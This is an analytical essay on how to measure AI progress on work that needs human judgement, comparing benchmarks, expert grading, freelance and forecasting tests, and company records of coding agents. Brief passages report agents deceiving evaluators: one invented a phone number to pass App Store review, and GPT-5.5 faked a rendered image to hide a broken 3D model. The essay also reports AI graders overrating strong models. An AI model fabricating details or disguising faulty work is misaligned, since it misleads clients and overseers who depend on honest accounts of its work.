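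Blind peer review would remove the bias of knowing who wrote a paper, and AI-written papers have passed it. Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also generate many papers cheaply and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a company that submitted 20 would have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

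Shadow evaluation tested only one generation of models, so it shows a gap between engineering and research judgement but not how fast each is improving. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, but a clean trend will be hard to obtain. Agents can look up a paper once it is public, so each generation needs new questions and new reviewers. If the next model's paper scores 4 out of 6, the model may be better, or it may have had an easier question or a more lenient reviewer.

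Researchers can also track research judgement over time with automated benchmarks. Todd describes a benchmark of research taste in which a model designs experiments to find, for example, the best way of adapting a model to a new task. A design scores higher if it needs less compute to reach the same result. Progress on the benchmark sped up around the start of 2026, at about the same time as the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. That counts against the view that only mathematics and coding have benefited. But the benchmark sets the goal in advance and scores the result automatically, so it doesn't test what the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst at, which was deciding which results would be worth having.

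### Single tasks in open settings

Shadow evaluations are a type of open-world evaluation, a class that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had proposed in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually involving live services and real users. People may step in when something unrelated to the skill under test blocks the agent. Researchers then read the record of what the agent did instead of reducing it to a single score.

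Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on, which inflates scores. Scores can also be too low, because an agent that could do the job may fail at a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or a badly built button. This second error also matters for judgement tasks, because an agent that never gets past the login page provides no evidence about its judgement.

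In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the program was the easy part and cost 25 dollars. The agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about 1,000 dollars, 97.5 percent of which went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

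Apple's approval is an outside decision that no test suite could have supplied, but it was a weak check on judgement because the agent had invented a phone number for the App Store review process. A reviewer who accepts work sees the result and may never learn how the agent produced it. Reading the log revealed the invented number.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these evaluations are poorly suited to measuring a trend. Two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. The web also changes, so an agent that repeats the task a year later has more information to draw on, possibly including reports of the first attempt. However, a single success is enough to show that something has become possible, so the evaluations can still provide early warning.

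Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a top ranking doesn't guarantee acceptable work. Because every model failed and the headline result records only pass or fail, it can't show whether the newer models came closer to passing.

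### Code that passes and code that maintainers want

Software allows a cleaner comparison, because experts can review the same code that automatic tests check. When a programmer proposes a change to a shared project, the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it (add it to the official version). They use tests to check whether the program still behaves as expected, but they also care whether the code is readable and documented, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether anyone will want to maintain it in three years.

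Kapoor and colleagues mention audits of whether maintainers would accept the bug fixes that models submit on SWE-bench. They regard these audits as a partial repair to the benchmark, but the audits are more valuable than that for separating kinds of gap, because they change only the grader and keep the same task, model and code.

Even here the result depends on how one measures progress. Suppose maintainers would consistently merge half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. If the pass rate rises from 40 to 80 percent over two years, the share of all attempts that maintainers would merge rises from 20 to 40 percent. The mergeable share has risen half as much as the pass rate in percentage points, but both have doubled. The odds of passing have risen sixfold, and the odds of being mergeable less than threefold. The most informative figure is the share of passing code that maintainers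 would merge. If it rises from one generation of models to the next, models are catching up on qualities the tests don't measure. If it falls, training against tests is probably producing code that does little more than pass them.

Maintainers also reject many changes written by people, so determining how much of the shortfall is due to the models requires comparing the AI figure with a human one.

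### The price of a trend

METR's own staff are cautious about drawing conclusions from their judgement tasks. Faisal quotes Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, who told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Faisal adds that the small number of judgement tasks makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. METR (2026) also limited the main conclusion of its Claude Mythos 5.2 evaluation, calling the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

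Suppose experts would accept 45 percent of the work from one generation of models and 55 percent from the next. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 percent threshold, a study would need about 390 graded pieces from each generation. If each piece takes an expert a day to grade, one person would need more than three working years to grade them all. Giving both generations the same tasks would reduce the number of pieces needed, as would grading on a finer scale than accept or reject. Showing that the improvement was slower than on checkable tasks would require still more data.

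Disagreement between graders raises the cost of grading, since getting a second opinion on every piece doubles the hours. Qualified people may also be hard to find. According to Antipov, METR often couldn't recruit experts who could beat the best models at programming and optimisation, and it used specialists' estimates instead of measured human times for 31 of the 36 new tasks.

Letting a model do the grading saves effort. GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, was designed for expert graders, but Kapoor and colleagues note that its results commonly come from a version graded by a language model. Results from METR's evaluation-design task give a reason to distrust trends obtained this way. Model graders agreed fairly well with the researchers when scoring designs by weaker models, but were too generous to designs by models as strong as themselves or stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1,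 Opus 5.5 rated some of GPT-6 Astra's designs 0.2 higher on average than a human expert did.

An error of that kind can make scores show progress where there was none. Suppose experts would give three successive model generations 0.5 each. An AI grader about as strong as the newest model would score the two older ones correctly but give the newest 0.7, so the chart would show a sudden improvement in judgement. A stronger grader would bring the newest model back down to 0.5, but the error would recur with the next release.

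## Comparisons with professionals on paid work, clinical decisions and event forecasts

When graders compare an AI's work with something a professional has already finished, such as an architect's floor plan from 2023, the standard stays the same from one generation of models to the next. Researchers have compared AI with skilled people on freelance projects, office work, medical decisions and forecasts of world events, and for some of these tests they now have scores for more than a year of successive models.

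### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly for paying clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and dropped those that need physical labour, a long wait for results or more than a web browser to evaluate. They advertised in the remaining 43 categories and bought samples of past work from the freelancers they hired. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the finished product. One brief calls for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

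An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators therefore apply standards that nobody has fully written down, as contextual judgement requires. They also know which work is the human's, which could bias their decisions.

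The evaluators agreed on whether to accept a project 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears because almost all the AI work failed in 2025. Two evaluators who each accepted 3 percent of projects at random would agree 94.2 percent of the time. When the evaluators compared two AI deliverables, they agreed 56.9 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work became more complex, so recent scores may depend more on the evaluators' taste than early ones did.

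The best score has risen quickly:

| Results published | Best model | Automation rate (percent) | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 99 |

The July figure is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that early press reports gave 16.1 percent because US export controls had interrupted the testing after 218 projects. The November figure is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1. With 240 projects, a score near 41 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the jump is too large to be due to chance.

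Better equipment explains some of the rise. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. They also had a critic, a second agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results. In the shadow evaluations of AI research, however, agents mostly answered criticism by adding caveats. Criticism of a visible fault in a floor plan may therefore be easier to act on than criticism of the choice of a research question.

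Many of the early failures weren't failures of judgement. In 2025 the evaluators found that 35.7 percent of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6 percent included corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the brief called for eight minutes. A model can gain a lot on this index by finishing the job and saving it in the right format. Poor quality, the most common complaint at 45.6 percent, is closer to a failure of judgement, and it was still a problem in July. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crude up close, and no client would have accepted it.

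The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. The judge opened files in the proper applications, and its threshold was set so that its scores matched human decisions on four older models. It accepted far too much work from newer models, including 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, when people accepted 6.25 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which is the kind of skill that AI agents lack. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

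### Office work with the context supplied

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, is better known than the RLI, and AI does much better on it. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). For each task, another expert in the same occupation compares two deliverables, one from a person and one from an AI, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties, so a score of about 50 percent means experts find its work about as good as a professional's.

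The model receives a detailed request and any reference files it needs, and it delivers its work in one go, without having to find out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when the task included more context, so a high score partly reflects the context supplied by the person who wrote the request.

GDPval described progress up to 2025 as roughly linear, with the best models approaching the experts. By OpenAI's own figures, the share of tasks on which its models matched or beat the experts then rose sharply, from 38.8 percent for GPT-5 to 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the automation rate, or share of projects completed acceptably, was 1.7 percent for GPT-5 and 2.1 or 2.5 percent for GPT-5.2, depending on settings. GPT-5 completed four projects and GPT-5.2 completed five or six, a difference that chance could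 easily produce. AI's progress on freelance work became clear within months, so anyone who had inferred a plateau from December's automation rate alone would have been wrong. Comparisons between pairs of AI deliverables showed progress earlier. In October 2025 newer models already tended to rank above older ones, even though nearly all of their work was unacceptable.

Comparable GDPval results for the newest models are scarce. OpenAI published none for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (October 2026). Companies often report GDPval-AA instead, a version in which a language model grades the work and the results are Elo ratings. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* repeats ratings of 1932 for Fable 5 and 1890 for Claude Opus 4.8. On the usual Elo scale, a 42-point lead means winning about 56 percent of comparisons. These ratings compare the models with one another but don't show how often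 a human expert would prefer a model's work to a professional's.

The same work can look much better or worse depending on how it is scored. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra satisfied 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. But when Epoch AI counted only tasks done to the standard it expects of employees, even the later Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra passed none. A model that has a 0.65 probability of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, independently of the others, would meet all ten only about 1 percent of the time. In February another Epoch AI researcher, Anson Ho, had tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. Ho used different tasks and grading, so the two results can't be compared to estimate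 a rate of progress.

### Ratings from workers in many occupations

The broadest evidence is from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves, and wrote up to two specific examples of each. They collected answers to each example from 5 of 41 models. People with experience in the occupation then rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it. A 7 means the work is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

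Across all the models, 60 percent of answers were good enough to use, 49.7 percent were at least as good as an average worker's and 27 percent were better. Acceptance varied less between kinds of work than one might expect:

| Job family | Usable without edits (percent) | Average human time (hours) | Change in log-odds when a task is ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9 | 3.8 | −0.06 (not distinguishable from 0) |
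| Office and administrative support | 63.9 | 3.2 | −0.14 |
| Community and social service | 61.5 | 11.2 | −0.24 |
| Management | 56.0 | 16.8 | −0.28 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6 | 20.2 | −0.29 |
| Business and financial | 55.6 | 13.7 | −0.18 |
| Legal | 49.8 | 10.1 | 0.07 (not distinguishable from 0) |

Managers' work presumably involves more judgement than programmers' work, yet workers accepted AI answers about equally often in the two job families. Newer models also improved by broadly similar amounts across job families, with a few exceptions. Both findings are evidence against a large difference between occupations in how fast AI improves. But the survey left out much of what makes management hard. Every task had to fit in a prompt with all the relevant information, and answers could not exceed 700 words. The survey also included only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that AI would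 save at least 10 percent of the time.

Measured in log-odds, the scale used earlier for capability indices, AI improved about two and a half times as fast on software tasks as on the tasks in the survey. For a survey task that takes a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. That is a log-odds rise of 0.44 in 15 months, or about 0.35 a year. METR's time horizon for software tasks doubled about every 131 days over roughly the same period, which is 6.9-fold growth a year. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original data, they found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08. Together, these two figures imply a rise of about 0.91 a year on a software task of fixed length.

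Comparing doubling times leads to the opposite conclusion. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months in their survey, faster than METR's 4.3 months (131 days). But the survey's doubling time is misleadingly short because success there hardly depends on task length. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They're right to, because a worker who gets a usable answer seven times in ten instead of six has seen a modest improvement, whatever the doubling time.

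Noise in the ratings could account for some of the slower progress. If raters reject 15 percent of answers regardless of quality, success can't exceed 85 percent, and a rise from 60 to 70 percent covers more of the remaining distance. Rescaled to that ceiling, the improvement is 0.53 a year, which narrows the gap with software but doesn't close it. The workers rated only AI answers, so the survey doesn't measure how often they would have rejected a competent colleague's. The data also end in 2025, before the latest acceleration.

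Other studies disagree about whether longer jobs are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased, and decided not to calculate time horizons from them. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. On the office tasks in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), both people and models scored lower on the longer ones. People scored zero on 29 percent of the office tasks, compared with 38 percent for the AI model with the fewest zeros. Without human scores like these, a reader could blame every AI failure on poor judgement when some of the tasks are just hard to complete.

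### Medical decisions on which doctors disagree

The script concordance test is one of the few established tests of judgement under uncertainty because its questions, unlike those in most medical benchmarks, have no single correct answer. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information. For example, a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung of a patient with sudden chest pain, then learns that the patient took a long flight the day before. The test-taker rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

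A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions. The mark for each answer is the number of doctors who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six out of ten doctors choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, an answer of +1 scores 1, an answer of +2 scores 0.5, an answer of 0 scores 0.17, and a negative answer scores nothing.

The doctors on this panel would average 0.77 on the question because some of them disagree with the majority. A model that always predicted the majority view would score 1 without being better at diagnosis than any of them. High scores on such a test thus suggest that a model can predict how doctors weigh evidence, which is useful but not quite the same as weighing it well.

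In 2025 Liam McCoy and colleagues gave 750 questions of this kind to a range of language models, in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*. The models did about as well as medical students, but worse than senior trainees and fully qualified doctors, and they chose the extreme answers too often. OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8 percent. The older GPT-4o scored 63.9 percent and beat several newer reasoning models, even though reasoning models had made large gains in mathematics over the same period. This fits a rate gap, but the evidence is a single comparison of models from 2024 and 2025, and o3's lead could be the start of a rise.

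Overconfidence also appears when models only have to pass on a doctor's uncertainty. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a set of 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia", graded on five levels. The three language models they tested kept the original wording at rates that were often below 50%, and had trouble telling neighbouring levels apart. Changing "possible" to "probable" can lead a doctor to skip a test or start a treatment. The study didn't compare successive generations of models, so it doesn't show whether newer ones do better.

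These results are hard to reconcile with the O\*NET survey, in which workers found 64.9 percent of healthcare answers usable, unless the tasks differed. Much of a clinician's written work is routine, and a model can do it acceptably without weighing conflicting evidence. The average score for an occupation can therefore rise while performance on its hardest decisions barely improves.

### Forecasting world events

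Forecasting is easier to score than most judgement tasks. A forecaster has to decide which facts matter and how much to trust them, and although nobody can check the forecast when it is made, months later it can be compared with what happened.

*ForecastBench* (2024), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, introduced a benchmark that regularly generates sets of 1,000 questions about the future from prediction markets and public data series. Because nobody knows the answers when the models respond, the models can't have memorised them. One question was whether people would widely attribute a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, made forecasts on a sample of 200 questions. The researchers also tested 17 language models.

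They scored forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80 percent chance, a forecaster who says 80 percent can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16, while one who says 90 percent can expect 0.17. Even a forecaster with perfect judgement can't expect a score of zero, because the world is partly unpredictable.

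According to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026), the superforecasters averaged 0.096 in the first round and the public averaged 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it was given the crowd's forecast. Access to that forecast closed most of its gap with the public, but the improved score partly reflects the crowd's judgement.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, fitted a straight line to the best models' scores over time and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. At the time, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 on a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. November 2026 has now passed, but many of the questions models answered that month haven't resolved,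 so the newest models' scores won't settle for months.

One system may have matched superforecasters much earlier. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a forecasting system whose results on 498 ForecastBench questions were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The questions came from the 2024 study, so the outcomes were already known when Bridgewater reported its results. Researchers who test a system on past events have to stop it from finding out what happened, which is difficult if it can search the web.

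Finding two forecasters "indistinguishable" is also a weaker result than finding them "equal". Suppose the difference between their Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 498 questions, the average difference then has a standard error of about 0.007, so a test would often miss a true gap of 0.01, which is nearly half the gap between the public and the superforecasters in 2024. *Foresight Arena* cites an earlier result in which a group of 12 language models was indistinguishable from human forecasters, but that result used 31 questions. With the same spread, its standard error would be 0.027, larger than the entire gap between the public and the superforecasters.

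Steady improvement towards the best human forecasters is good evidence against a plateau, and it fits a level gap in which models match superforecasters a year or two after they match the public. But forecasting may be a poor guide to judgement in general, because it is partly a checkable task. Developers can train models on thousands of past questions with known outcomes, but nobody could build a training set like that for the foundation officer's choice between two research projects.

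### Comparing the curves

The RLI is the only one of these tests with results for both 2025 models and the best models of late 2026, so it allows a rough comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 (ECI 150) completed 1.7 percent of the freelance projects, GPT-6 Astra (169) completed 20.8 percent, and Fable 5.2 (174) completed 41.3 percent. The log-odds of success rose by 0.14 per ECI point between GPT-5 and Astra, and by 0.20 per point between Astra and Fable 5.2. GPT-5's score is based on only four completed projects, so the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. But there is no sign that performance on freelance work is falling behind the index.

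Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 allow a closer comparison, because the same two models took all of these tests:

| Test | Fable 5.1 (percent) | Fable 5.2 (percent) | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading charts) | 44.8 | 73.4 | 1.22 |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9 | 41.3 | 1.17 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research by agents) | 52.6 | 74.6 | 0.97 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3 | 69.9 | 0.59 |
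| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 65.6 | 74.2 | 0.41 |

Freelance work improved about twice as much as programming and nearly three times as much as expert questions. This looks like the reverse of a rate gap, with work that people grade catching up on work that a program can check, but it is only one step between two models. The chart-reading result suggests that better vision may explain the improvement. Many RLI projects involve design, 3D models or video, and an agent that can't see its mistakes can't fix them. If Fable 5.2 gained mainly from better vision, its score could more than double while its sense of what a client wants stayed about the same.

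The O\*NET survey is less exposed to this problem because its tasks and answers are all text, and its progress looks slowest. Of these studies, it gives the strongest support for a rate gap, although it covers an earlier period than the recent RLI results. To find out whether progress on text-based work has sped up since then, Mertens and colleagues would need to give late-2026 models the same tasks and have workers rate the answers on the same scale.

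Even then, the grading method could determine which model scores higher. Anthropic reports results on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, in two ways. Fable 5.2 meets 66.1 percent of the grading criteria, compared with 61.2 percent for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo rating, at 1800 to 1785.

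## Records and trials of AI in actual jobs

Company records of employees handing part of their own work to AI include the vague requests, missing facts and changes of plan that benchmark designers leave out. Nobody has to design a test, because the employee who made the request knows what it was for and usually finds out whether the result was useful. But employees choose what to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what AI does well, so a rising success rate may reflect better AI, better choices or both.

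### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI has published the most detailed records so far, covering the coding agents its researchers use throughout the day to write code, run experiments and find faults. Its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the method. An AI agent judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and doesn't plot success rates based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

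In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) compared how often coding agents succeeded without human intervention in March and October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results and notes that OpenAI had updated its method. The success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, it was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

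These rates count only unaided success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes agents as failing 75 percent of the serving-code tasks, but that figure includes any task an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one such intervention.

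The difference between 79 and 25 percent isn't explained by whether a task needs judgement or can be checked. A programmer can test serving code by running it, while monitoring a training run means noticing that something looks wrong, often without a fixed rule. But monitoring may be easier to get right without any skill. If three quarters of checks concern healthy runs, an agent that always reports that nothing is wrong will be correct 75 percent of the time.

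The success rates exclude uncertain outcomes, so they describe the more easily checked part of what researchers delegate and leave out much of the work that needs judgement. Later runs show whether an agent's repair to a faulty program worked, but a classifier may find no outcome when the agent advises a researcher to drop one experiment and start another.

The classifier could also overrate newer agents, as AI graders overrated strong models in METR's evaluation-design task. That would inflate October's figures more than March's. Each of OpenAI's task-length bands spans only a factor of two, and a fifth of METR's length estimates were off by more than a factor of four, so many tasks are probably in the wrong band.

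### What researchers delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise in success may not be due to better models alone. Suppose agents succeed on 60 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of tasks that need judgement, and never improve at either. If 26 percent of the delegated tasks are routine, overall success is 23 percent. If researchers learn to keep the judgement tasks for themselves and the routine share rises to 72 percent, overall success rises to 46 percent. That would match the whole improvement on tasks of two to four hours.

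Changes in what researchers delegate can hide progress just as easily. If agents improved to 80 percent success on routine tasks and 20 percent on judgement tasks, but researchers became so confident in them that only 5 percent of delegated tasks were routine, overall success would still be 23 percent.

OpenAI's September data suggest that changes in what researchers delegated to agents could have both lowered and raised the success rate. Researchers were handing over higher-level and longer tasks more often, which would lower it. Grouping tasks by length removes some of that effect, but not the effect of harder tasks of the same length. Researchers' use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs had also grown notably since January, and monitoring has a high success rate. Nobody outside the company can tell which change affected the success rate more.

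Median daily use per researcher also rose, from just over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October. OpenAI attributes growth in this figure to more activity, more expensive models and changes in the software around the models, among other things. An agent with a larger budget for each task can try more approaches, so part of the improvement may come from higher spending rather than a better model.

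Rerunning old work would separate these effects. OpenAI could store a sample of March's requests, with the files as they were then, and give them to October's agents with the same budget. The tasks would be identical, so changes in delegation couldn't affect the result. This would work less well for requests that a researcher revised halfway through, which are often the ones that need judgement.

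Anthropic uses a measure that is less affected by task selection. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by how long a person would spend on them. Because the percentage is a share of the company's work, employees can't raise it by withholding difficult tasks from Claude. But it rises when they become more willing to delegate, even if the model hasn't improved, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

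### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

According to Newsroom America's summary of *MIT Technology Review*, OpenAI found that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The disagreement is over how large the gap is and whether it is growing. The strongest claims on both points come from Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who had argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) against expecting AI to improve itself explosively.

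Naam compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those estimated from company data, both at 80 percent success. He gets the benchmark horizon by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into an expected horizon on METR's tasks. The company horizons come from OpenAI's records and from figures Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. For matched models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

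Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September should have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but finds that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

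Part of the gap may come from measuring task length differently. METR's task lengths mostly reflect newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's experiment. OpenAI's are estimates of how long "a human" would take. If those estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the gap shrinks from a factor of 33 to between 2 and 7, but if they assume a newcomer, no correction is needed. At METR's current doubling time, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months, and a factor of 2 to 7 is a delay of 3 to 10 months.

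Naam lists three objections to his argument, including that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. That objection is fair for the larger numbers, because a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent implies more than 100 hours at 50 percent, far above the 16 hours beyond which METR considered its older suite unreliable. But even the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found possible in the horizons would only reduce 33 to about 14.

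Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. This could explain much of the difference between the figure of 133, which compares OpenAI's records with the best model from any company, and the figure of 33, which matches the models, but it can't explain the 33 itself.

### Tasks that no agent could finish

The remaining objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, has the largest effect. A researcher may ask for a file that doesn't exist, forget to give the agent access to a machine, or abandon the project halfway through. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but company records include them.

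If 15 percent of tasks are impossible whatever their length, an agent has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. With a success curve as steep as the one used earlier for METR's tasks, this cuts the 80 percent horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50 percent horizon by only a third. This alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to about 7-fold. If 20 percent of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80 percent horizon.

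Impossible tasks can also make progress look slower than it is. Horizons can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's four success rates by counting tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7, then drawing an S-shaped curve through the two points for each month. The curve gives a horizon at any success rate. The last row of the table repeats the calculation assuming that agents can't finish 40 percent of tasks without help, however capable they are.

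| Assumption | Horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could finish any task | 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Agents could finish any task | 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| 40 percent of tasks always need help | 50 percent of the other tasks | 1 hour 53 minutes | 7 hours 26 minutes | 3.9-fold |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow 3.8-fold over the same seven months. The 80 percent horizon fell far short of that, as Naam argues, and its October value is close to his figure of 12 minutes. The 50 percent horizon fell short by much less. But if 40 percent of tasks always need help, horizons on the rest have grown as fast as METR's trend.

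Nobody has measured the share of tasks that always need help, and 40 percent would be high. The share must be lower for the shortest tasks if agents already complete 80 percent of those that take about 12 minutes. A share of 40 percent is more plausible for tasks of several hours, which are more likely to need a decision from the researcher along the way.

The 80 percent horizon is also fragile because neither band has a success rate near 80 percent, so the estimate depends on extending the curve a long way. If October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and it would have more than doubled since March. The 50 percent horizon would be only 8 minutes longer.

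Success rates have kept pace with the benchmarks. The log-odds of success rose by 1.05 on tasks of two to four hours and by 1.28 on tasks of four to eight hours. At the pace METR currently measures, the log-odds of success on a benchmark task of fixed length would have risen by 0.6 to 1.2, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If researchers got better at choosing what to delegate, the true improvement was smaller.

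The records are good evidence that agents do worse on real research work than on benchmarks, but weak evidence that they are improving more slowly on it. Naam's finding that the gap is widening relies on a few months of horizons measured at 80 percent success. The same success rates also fit a constant gap on most delegated work and a plateau on the part that always needs a person. Counting interventions by cause would help distinguish these explanations. The remaining problem is access if agents increasingly need help only because they lack a password, and judgement if they still need someone to tell them which result matters.

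### Trials with experienced developers

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because the researchers control when people may use AI. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source software developers. In this type of trial, developers list tasks they need to do, and the researchers randomly choose the ones on which AI is allowed. The two groups of tasks are alike on average, so a difference in working time must come from AI or from luck.

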